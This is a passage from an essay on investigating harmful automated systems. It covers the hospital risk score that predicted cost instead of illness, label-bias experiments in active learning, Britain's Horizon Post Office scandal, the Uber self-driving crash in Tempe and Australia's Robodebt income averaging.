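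The illness model's 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses to decide whom to swap, while a model has to predict illness from earlier records. The simulation therefore measures how large the disparity was, and the illness model is a better guide to how much of it a new target could remove.

The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new score required no data from new patients and reduced the excess of illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

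This was a specification failure. The health systems used the scores to identify patients with complex health needs, but the model was trained to predict cost, so it ranked some healthier people above sicker ones.

### Why organisations choose the wrong target

Predicting cost was an understandable choice. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, point out that American hospitals keep meticulous records of insurance claims to get paid. People building medical models therefore have detailed data on cost, but no database has a column for "health need". Obermeyer and colleagues note that cost can also appear to be an effective proxy for health by some measures of accuracy.

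*Problem formulation* is the step of turning a broad aim into a quantity that a model can predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) observed data scientists at a company doing this as they tried to find promising customers for car loans. The client wanted better "quality" customers, but no dataset records quality. The team had to define it, and changed the definition depending on what data it could get and what it thought it could predict. Passi and Barocas found that such teams rarely discuss fairness explicitly when making these choices, although the choices largely determine whom the model will favour.

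A wrongly chosen prediction target is hard to find afterwards. A data scientist may pick the target quickly because it is available, and everyone later treats the choice as a technical detail. The formal specification, if there is one, may begin with "predict next year's cost" and omit the original request to find the sickest patients. An investigator who starts from the specification will then find that the model meets it.

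### Telling the two faults apart

An investigator can tell missing data from a wrong target by measuring the model's errors against both the label it learned from and an independent measure of what the organisation wanted to know.

| Check | Missing data | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against the training label | Larger for the harmed group | Can be equal for both groups |
| Training label against an independent measure | Agrees about equally well for both groups | Agrees less well for the harmed group |
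| More records of the harmed group | The model improves on both measures | The model may improve against the label only |

The hospital software passed the first check but failed the second. The face services failed the first because they could not reliably produce the labels their makers had asked for. A model can also fail both checks, and then it needs both repairs.

The second check is harder because it requires data beyond the label. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with illness because they had medical records as well as bills. Many organisations have only the label, so they test the model against the same quantity it learned from, which cannot reveal that the target is wrong.

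### An experiment on collecting more data

Li and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation collects more data without making the second check. They call the fault *label bias*. Let Y* be the quantity that an organisation really wants to predict, Ỹ the label in its records, and G the group a person belongs to. The label is biased if, for some group g₀,

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀).

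A label is biased if it is right more often for one group than for everyone else. If a hospital's label correctly identified need in 95% of white patients and 80% of Black patients, it would be biased. Li and colleagues stress that nobody can detect this from the data alone, because it depends on Y*, the value the label is meant to capture, and Y* depends on what the model is for. For example, the same income figures are a correct label for a model meant to predict income but a biased one for a model meant to predict skill.

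This definition of a biased label is narrower than "wrong target". A label that missed a fifth of the ill people in every group would count as unbiased, but using it would still direct help to the wrong patients. The formula also measures only how often the label is right, so it would not detect a label that wrongly called 10% of one group ill and 10% of another group healthy, even though this would disadvantage the second group.

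The experiment concerned *active learning*, a method for saving money on labels. A model starts with a few labelled examples and then chooses which others it would be most useful to have labelled. Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing:

- **Random sampling** picks examples by chance.
- **Uncertainty sampling** picks the examples the model is least sure about.
- **Adaptive sampling** often picks from whichever group the model currently serves worse.
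- **Adaptive sampling with uncertainty** does the same, but takes the least certain examples from that group.
- **Fair active learning** weighs the model's uncertainty against the expected improvement in a measure of fairness.

The last three methods are meant to reduce bias. All of them measure fairness against the recorded label, so they rely on that label being correct.

The first dataset comes from the 1994 US census and records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only about a tenth of the women. Li and colleagues imagined an organisation that uses income as a stand-in for another quantity, such as what people deserve to earn for their skills. To simulate that quantity, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women below $50,000 until women had positive labels at the same rate as men. Given those approximate shares, the recorded label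 was wrong for about 23 in every 100 women and for none of the men.

The second dataset contained real judgments of 1,471 Twitter posts, some in African American English. About ten paid workers had judged whether each post was offensive. Earlier research had found that such workers tend to mark harmless posts in this dialect as offensive. Li and colleagues used a majority vote of workers who had been told to consider the context as the true answer. They used the judgment of whichever worker had shown the greatest bias against the dialect as the recorded label, which they describe as a worst case.

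In both cases, the models learned only from the recorded labels. They started with ten examples, five from each group. The income models then acquired up to 200 labels one at a time, and the language models acquired ten at a time over 60 rounds. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten random splits of the data and tested each model against both the recorded labels and the true ones.

### More data, more bias

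Li and colleagues report the results of fair active learning in most detail for income. The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, and the difference shrank as the data grew. An organisation watching these figures would have concluded that the extra data was worth the money. But when judged by the true labels, the model was less accurate for women, and more data widened the difference.

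The same happened with the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies. The method was meant to close the gap in this rate. Women started ahead on the recorded labels, and the gap closed after about 80 new examples, when it would have been tempting to stop and declare success. But on the true labels, women started behind and the gap widened.

The language models produced a similar pattern under uncertainty sampling. The difference in accuracy between posts in the two dialects approached zero on the recorded labels, but on the true labels the models became steadily less accurate for African American English than for other posts. Li and colleagues report that the remaining methods gave similar results on both datasets.

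A plausible explanation is that an untrained model makes mistakes more or less at random, and that as it learns, it gets better at reproducing the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. In the income data, it learns that women are rarely successful. The better it matches the recorded labels, the more likely it is to be wrong about women whose true label is positive.

The recorded labels in the experiment would mislead an investigator in two more ways. Judged by the recorded income labels, the model appeared to serve men worse, so a method designed to help the disadvantaged group would have collected more data about men. Of the five methods Li and colleagues compared, uncertainty sampling was the least fair on the true labels of both datasets but looked the fairest on the recorded ones, so an organisation that chose the method with the best fairness score would have chosen uncertainty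 sampling.

The fairness constraints failed for the same reason as the extra data. Fair active learning narrowed a gap on the recorded labels, roughly as designed. But those labels understated women's success, so a model that performed equally well on them for men and women still performed unequally at predicting actual success.

This is the most direct evidence here that a wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair, but it has limits. Because Li and colleagues changed the women's labels at random, nothing in the data distinguished those women from others, and a model that predicted the recorded label perfectly was bound to be wrong about them. The direction of the income gap therefore comes in large part from how they built the simulation. It is more informative that the gap grew as the data did. The language data avoids this problem but relies on deliberately selected bad judgments, and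 its "true" labels may contain some bias too. Both experiments were small, and neither involved a hospital or a real decision about anyone.

Li and colleagues' results are a reason to check the label before collecting more data, though the researchers do not conclude that organisations should stop collecting it. More faces very probably helped the companies in the 2018 audit, because their labels were sound.

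### Is a bad label just bad data?

Some people will object that the distinction is artificial because a label is part of the dataset, so a wrong label means the data is wrong and "biased data" was the correct diagnosis.

The objection is strongest where the organisation chose the right quantity but measured it badly. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Li and colleagues cite research in which these devices missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A model that learns to adjust ventilators from such readings has the right target, blood oxygen, but its labels are less accurate for Black patients. Li and colleagues call this *label measurement bias*, and it is reasonable to call it a data problem.

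A faulty oximeter is a different problem from unrepresentative data. If the hospital adds thousands more Black patients measured with the same device, the model will learn the device's errors more thoroughly. The hospital needs a better device or a way to correct the readings. "Biased data" describes both the missing faces and the faulty oximeter, so a manager who hears only that phrase may well order more records in both cases.

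The oximeter measured oxygen inaccurately. The billing department recorded the cost of care accurately, but cost was not what the model was supposed to predict. Li and colleagues call this mismatch a *construct gap*, where the recorded quantity differs from the wanted one even when the record is perfect. One way to tell a construct gap from a measurement error is to ask what the people who made the record were trying to measure. If they were trying to measure what the model is supposed to predict, the organisation should improve the measurement; otherwise, it should change the target.

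Labels based on human judgment can have both faults. An employer might use past promotions as a label for ability. This leaves a construct gap, because promotion is not the same thing as ability, and the managers' prejudices may also have biased their decisions. Replacing a label can also exchange one fault for the other. Switching from cost to recorded illnesses corrects the construct gap but can introduce a measurement bias against patients who seldom see a doctor.

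Microsoft researchers made a similar distinction when the company announced its improved face software. Ece Kamar called the fix mainly a technical challenge. She thought it was harder to know what to do when a system is biased because society is biased than when its dataset is incomplete. Her colleague Hanna Wallach said that systems trained to mimic decisions in a biased society "will necessarily reproduce its biases". Amazon's résumé tool, which learned from the company's earlier hiring, is an example.

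### Can a better target close the gap?

Suppose the hospital replaces cost with illness, measures illness perfectly, and has plenty of records for every group. In *Target Specification Bias, Counterfactual Prediction, and Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare* (2023), the philosopher Eran Tal argues that the target may still be wrong, because people who make medical decisions often want to know what would happen under a particular course of care. Records show only what happened under the care each patient received. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias* and argues that it persists even without gaps in the data or inequalities in health.

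For example, suppose doctors send everyone with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and most of these patients survive. A model trained on deaths would learn that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. It would accurately predict deaths under the current practice, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would endanger these patients. The doctors wanted to know who would die without intensive care, and the records don't show this for patients who received it.

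The same applies to the care programme. Li and colleagues describe its purpose as finding the patients who would benefit most from it, who are not necessarily the sickest. One very sick patient might avoid two hospital stays because a nurse telephones every week, while another, just as sick, might get worse whatever the nurse does. Ranking patients by their number of illnesses would give both the same priority. The illness model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained therefore also predicted a proxy, though a much closer one than cost.

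Experiments can narrow this gap. If the hospital assigned some places at random, it could compare patients who got in with similar patients who did not, and estimate how much the programme helped each kind of patient. It still could not observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so it could estimate average effects for groups but not the effect on each person. Random assignment also means refusing some patients who would have ranked high on any list, which a hospital may be unwilling to do.

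Tal's argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found the correct label, but it gives much less support to the view that all proxies are equally bad. Changing the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, and a hospital could see that cost was the worse choice without a perfect measure of benefit. Tal also warns that a model tested only against recorded outcomes will seem more accurate than it is for the decision at hand. A post-mortem that recommends a new target should therefore state which decision the prediction is meant to inform and how the target still differs from what the decision-makers need to know.

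## When are the people at the controls really the cause?

An organisation that decides early that an operator was at fault may never examine the system, as it would if it suspected the data or the target variable. Britain's Post Office made this mistake for more than a decade with Horizon, the computer system that kept its branch accounts.

Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL built Horizon, and branches began using it in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run local post offices as self-employed contractors, entered their sales, payments and deliveries, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. They then counted what was there. If Horizon's figure was £50,000 and the count came to £44,000, the branch had a shortfall of £6,000.

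A shortfall means that a branch holds less cash than Horizon expects, but the accounts don't show which figure is wrong. Someone may have stolen £6,000 or handed it to a customer by mistake, so that the branch held too little. Or Horizon may have recorded £6,000 that never arrived, so that the branch held the right amount and the expected figure was too high.

### One delivery, recorded four times

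A bug that surfaced in October 2015 at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. The sub-postmistress was moving £8,000 to an outreach service, a part-time counter that a main branch supplies with cash. Mr Justice Fraser described the episode in his 2019 High Court judgment, *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*.

1. The main branch put £8,000 in a pouch, and Horizon recorded the pouch as sent.
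2. At the outreach counter, the sub-postmistress scanned the pouch's barcode and pressed Enter. Horizon added £8,000 to the cash that the counter should hold.
3. Horizon should then have closed the screen, but the screen stayed open as if the entry had not gone through.
4. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same pouch again. It eventually recorded the pouch four times.
5. The expected cash had now risen by £32,000, although only £8,000 had arrived. The counter appeared to be £24,000 short.

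An investigator could have told this apart from theft by comparing the two ends of the transfer. The records showed one pouch leaving and the same pouch arriving four times. If she had stolen £24,000, they would have shown different pouches arriving and the money from them missing.

Fujitsu searched the previous five years and found 112 duplicated pouches at 88 branches. Staff had corrected 108 of them at the time, which supports the Post Office's claim that its accounting checks caught many errors. But the bug persisted for those five years, probably because staff treated each duplicate as a separate accounting slip and did not ask why the slips kept occurring.

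The but-for test could also mislead an investigator here. The shortfall would not have arisen if the sub-postmistress had pressed Enter only once, so her conduct was a but-for cause. But she acted reasonably, since almost anyone would press the button again when a screen does not respond. The program was defective because a correct one would have ignored the extra presses.

### Why the Post Office rarely tested for a bug

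The Post Office generally demanded that sub-postmasters cover shortfalls, and for much of the period Horizon had no button for disputing one. At the end of an accounting period, a sub-postmaster could pay the missing money or choose to "settle centrally", which the Post Office treated as accepting a debt. Some falsely declared that all the cash was there so that they could open the next day. A computer error could therefore lead an honest person to sign a false statement, which prosecutors then presented as evidence of dishonesty.

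Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Its investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office brought most such cases as a private prosecutor, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided whether to prosecute.

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007, the High Court ruled that his signed accounts bound him unless he could show they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and no way to examine Horizon's internal workings, and the judge concluded that the system had worked properly. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

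The Post Office's reasoning was circular. It assumed that Horizon was sound, so it took a shortfall as proof that the sub-postmaster had stolen money or made a mistake. Repayments and guilty pleas then seemed to confirm that sub-postmasters were at fault, and the lack of successful challenges seemed to confirm that Horizon was sound. But sub-postmasters repaid money they had not taken because they feared losing their branches, and they lost in court because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence.

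Some of that evidence pointed the other way. In the autumn of 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that had made discrepancies disappear from the screen at around 60 branches but left them in the central accounts. A note of the discussion warned that the bug could affect current legal cases and help branches blame Horizon. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it cannot have caused her shortfall. But it was relevant to whether a jury should trust the makers' assurances about the system, and her lawyers did not know about it.

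About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted over the 16 years that the public inquiry examined, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. That is about 60 a year in a network of more than ten thousand branches. A manager could have believed that one sub-postmaster in every 150 or so was dishonest, so the number of convictions alone would not necessarily have exposed the fault. It was a reason to look at the transaction logs, which could have settled individual cases.

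### What the courts and the inquiry found

Fraser's judgment followed a claim by 555 sub-postmasters. As Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* notes, he concluded that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that this had happened many times. He considered the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "not remotely robust", and its replacement better but still faulty. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to claiming that the earth is flat. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

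The judgment didn't establish that every accused sub-postmaster was innocent. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 appeals and quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It considered whether the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures or there was independent evidence that money had gone missing. This is a form of the but-for test, because the court had to decide whether the case against the person would survive without the suspect evidence. In the three appeals it dismissed, it decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the case.

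To move faster, Parliament passed an Act in 2024 that quashed convictions by category, without a hearing for each person. Ministers accepted that it might clear some guilty people. By early 2026, the Act had quashed 611 convictions, and three redress schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The article also reports that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer.

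In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to victims and the compensation schemes. He found that some senior people at the Post Office knew that the older version of Horizon could make errors, and that some employees knew of bugs in its replacement. He could not rule out a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. A more substantial report was still to come at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) has tracked the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard since March 2026.

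The police are investigating whether anyone committed crimes in pursuing the sub-postmasters. They have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

The Post Office may have had another such system before Horizon. Some branches used Capture, a program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the program was faulty and that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

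### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone who relied on a computer's record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

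The defence can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution then has to prove that it was, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. But according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, someone without access to the computer system is unlikely to be able to get the evidence the defence needs.

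According to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* in Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall blames the change on two mistaken assumptions by the Law Commission: that operators can see most computer errors, and that most errors come from what operators type in. The Dalmellington bug fits neither assumption well. The sub-postmistress could see that a screen would not close, but she could not see the three extra entries it was creating. Her keystrokes triggered the error, but they were not mistakes.

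It is less certain how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Bentham's Gaze states that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. Both accounts could be right, because a presumption has the most effect when nobody thinks to challenge it. Castleton's case also suggests that repealing the presumption would not have been enough. He lost largely because a different rule made him disprove accounts he had signed.

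Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that reform cover software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required a court to be satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after the minister indicated a preference for acting through court rules.

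Ministers argued against abolition in 2024 on the grounds that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, asking how evidence on which so many cases rely could remain "above the law". Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, observed that criminal courts still function in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols.

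The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The draft is meant to make lawyers comply with two existing hearsay provisions, one about business records and the other about machine output that depends on information a person supplied. Neither provision requires proof that the software was sound. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June and which mostly took effect on 5 October, do not deal with computer evidence, so the presumption still stands.

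### Six seconds in Tempe

The Post Office blamed people who had often done nothing wrong. Elaine Herzberg's death involved a real failure by the operator, but also failures in the system and the company. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

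The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
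|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her |
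| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was still traveling at 39 miles an hour. She braked less than a second afterwards.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then usually treated her as standing still or moving along a lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

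Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another route while the driver had a chance to act. But it did not alert the driver until the second was over. If it then calculated that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

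The NTSB's account gives no sign that the code departed from this design. In the terms used for the hospital program, the software had a specification failure. Uber did not want its car to hit people who crossed between junctions, but it built software that did not account for them.

### The driver and the company

Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the self-driving system's display, but the NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, around when the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left.

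The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Tempe police calculated that such a driver could have stopped more than 40 feet short of her. Vasquez's inattention was therefore very probably a but-for cause of the death.

Several other factors also contributed to the collision. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its software, which began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The revision changed several things at once, so the test could not show how much each change mattered, but it does show that better software could have prevented the collision even with the driver looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions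 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Removing only the one-second delay would probably not have prevented the collision. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.5 metres per second. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared, so it needed 19.5² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop. It would still have hit her, but at a lower speed that she would have been more likely to survive, so the delay was a contributing cause.

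Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then removed one, leaving the driver alone on long, repetitive routes with nobody to notice if they used a phone. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, a problem known as automation complacency. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about it.

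The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not explicitly list the software's design, although it described the software's faults at length and criticised Uber for not assessing their risks.

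Under the but-for test, the inattention and the software design are both causes of the death and neither ranks above the other, so the test does not support the NTSB's order. That order seems to reflect the NTSB's view of what each party should have done, and of which failure came last. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, but the probable cause alone does not mention those earlier decisions.

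Prosecutors also treated the driver more harshly than Uber. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber's repairs went beyond what the probable cause or the prosecution would suggest. Before it resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. If it had blamed only Vasquez and replaced her, the next driver would have been alone in a car whose software still did not account for people crossing there.

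### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, even though the operator had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers but harms the operator.

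One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency supply. This made the accident worse, but they had relied on a misleading instrument.

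Elish's idea fits Horizon closely. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible for figures they could neither inspect nor correct, and this protected Horizon's reputation for years. The idea also helps explain Tempe, where Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, although engineers and managers had made several of the decisions that led to the death.

But the idea describes where the blame ends up, and an operator can be blamed too much and still deserve some blame. Vasquez's task was to watch the road, and she spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone. Some sub-postmasters probably did steal. Investigators who assumed that every accused operator was a moral crumple zone would repeat the Post Office's mistake of deciding the cause before looking at the evidence, and organisations could leave a dangerous or dishonest operator in place.

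Elish's concept is therefore most useful as a reason for suspicion when the people who built or bought a system write the post-mortem and blame the person nearest to the harm. Someone else should then check what that person could have done to prevent it.

### Could the operator have prevented it?

An investigator can begin with what the operator could see at the time, since an operator can respond to a fault's effects without understanding the fault. The sub-postmasters saw a total that did not match their cash, but they could not tell from the screen which was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island saw a light that suggested the opposite of the truth. Vasquez could not see the software changing its classification of Herzberg, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen.

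Operators who see a problem also need the time and authority to act on it. The right starting point for measuring that time is the last moment at which the operator could reasonably have behaved differently. Vasquez had about one second after she looked up, which was too little, and counting only that second would clear her. But she had looked down some five seconds earlier, and she was free to watch the road and brake at any time. Castleton hardly had a moment when he could have behaved differently. He reported the shortfalls repeatedly, but he had no power to investigate them, and the people he telephoned did. Authority can also exist only on paper, as with the doctors who may overrule an opioid risk score but fear for their licences if they do.

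The remaining check is the "substitution test", which the aviation researcher Neil Johnston proposed and James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, recommended in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator imagines someone else in the operator's place, with similar training and experience, who knows only what the operator knew at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, blaming the operator is inappropriate, and replacing the operator is unlikely to prevent another accident.

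An honest and competent substitute at Dalmellington would have got the same £24,000 shortfall, and one in Castleton's position would have had no better way to find out what was wrong. In Tempe, the answer depends on which substitute the investigator imagines. A driver who followed instructions would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but a typical driver, alone at night after months of uneventful trips, might also have started looking at a phone. Uber's supervisors rarely checked the recordings, so they had little idea how many of their drivers did this.

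Comparing Vasquez with a driver who follows instructions shows whether her conduct was a cause and whether she fell short of a fair standard. Comparing her with a typical driver shows whether replacing her would have made the next trip safer. Investigators need both comparisons, because using only the typical driver would excuse any bad habit that was common enough, and using only the driver who follows instructions would lead them to keep firing people without asking why the job produced so many failures.

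An investigator can sometimes compare staff with others who actually faced the same situation. In the invented care programme, suppose that 20 clinics each receive a correct list with ten severely ill patients from group B near the top. If 18 clinics admit nine or ten of these patients and two admit only one, the investigator has good reason to look at the conduct of the staff at those two, after checking that the clinics did not have fewer nurses or different instructions. If all 20 clinics admit only one, replacing the staff would probably achieve nothing. She should look instead at what the clinics have in common, such as a payment rule that makes these patients expensive to accept.

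These checks concern people who run a system or act on its results. Officials who order a harmful rule need to be assessed separately, because they could have chosen a different rule. For an operator, the evidence must date from the time of the decision, before anyone knew the outcome. The investigator needs the screen as it appeared, the instructions in force, and any calls for help that nobody followed up. Castleton alone made 91 such calls to the Post Office's helpline.

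## If a system does exactly what officials ordered, is that a specification failure or misuse?

Unlike the sub-postmasters who used Horizon, officials who order a harmful rule can change it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme followed the rule that officials had given it, and the rule was unlawful. Whether this was a specification failure or misuse depends on what the officials knew, how they responded to warnings, and whether they had the authority to change the rule.

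The fullest account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry, which could compel evidence. It dealt mainly with the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and devised the scheme, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

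### How income averaging created debts

Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Employers reported wages to the tax office but did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Human Services compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system used *income averaging*, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's reporting period, often the whole year.

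Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. Her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have had undeclared income in every fortnight she received benefits.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The woman was entitled to the full $600 and owes nothing. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would get only $150, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. A 10% penalty raises the demand to $6,435.

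Her neighbour earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, received benefits for the last 13 fortnights and declared no income. His employer also reports $26,000, and this time averaging gives the correct overpayment of $5,850. The annual total is the same for both people, so it can't show which of them declared too little.

In this example the tax data are accurate and the code divides as instructed. The real system did have bugs: the Royal Commission found that it sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and that it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing those bugs would have removed some false debts, but the woman would still have received her demand. The software was not the source of the false inference, because Human Services made the same inference in a 2015 version of the scheme in which staff did the work by hand but still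 relied on the tax figures when nobody replied.

The department did not need better data either. For years it had compared the same kind of tax data with people's declarations, but treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details of each payment. After September 2016, the online system sent 20,000 letters a week. The harm came from treating an average as proof, and automation made that harm much larger.

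### Who had to prove the debt

The old reviews were expensive because officers had to make inquiries, so the scheme passed that work to the recipients. People had to show what they had earned in individual fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. Some of those who logged in confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it.

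Human Services had reason to expect that many people would not reply, because only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people in the online scheme (76%) had debts based on averaging.

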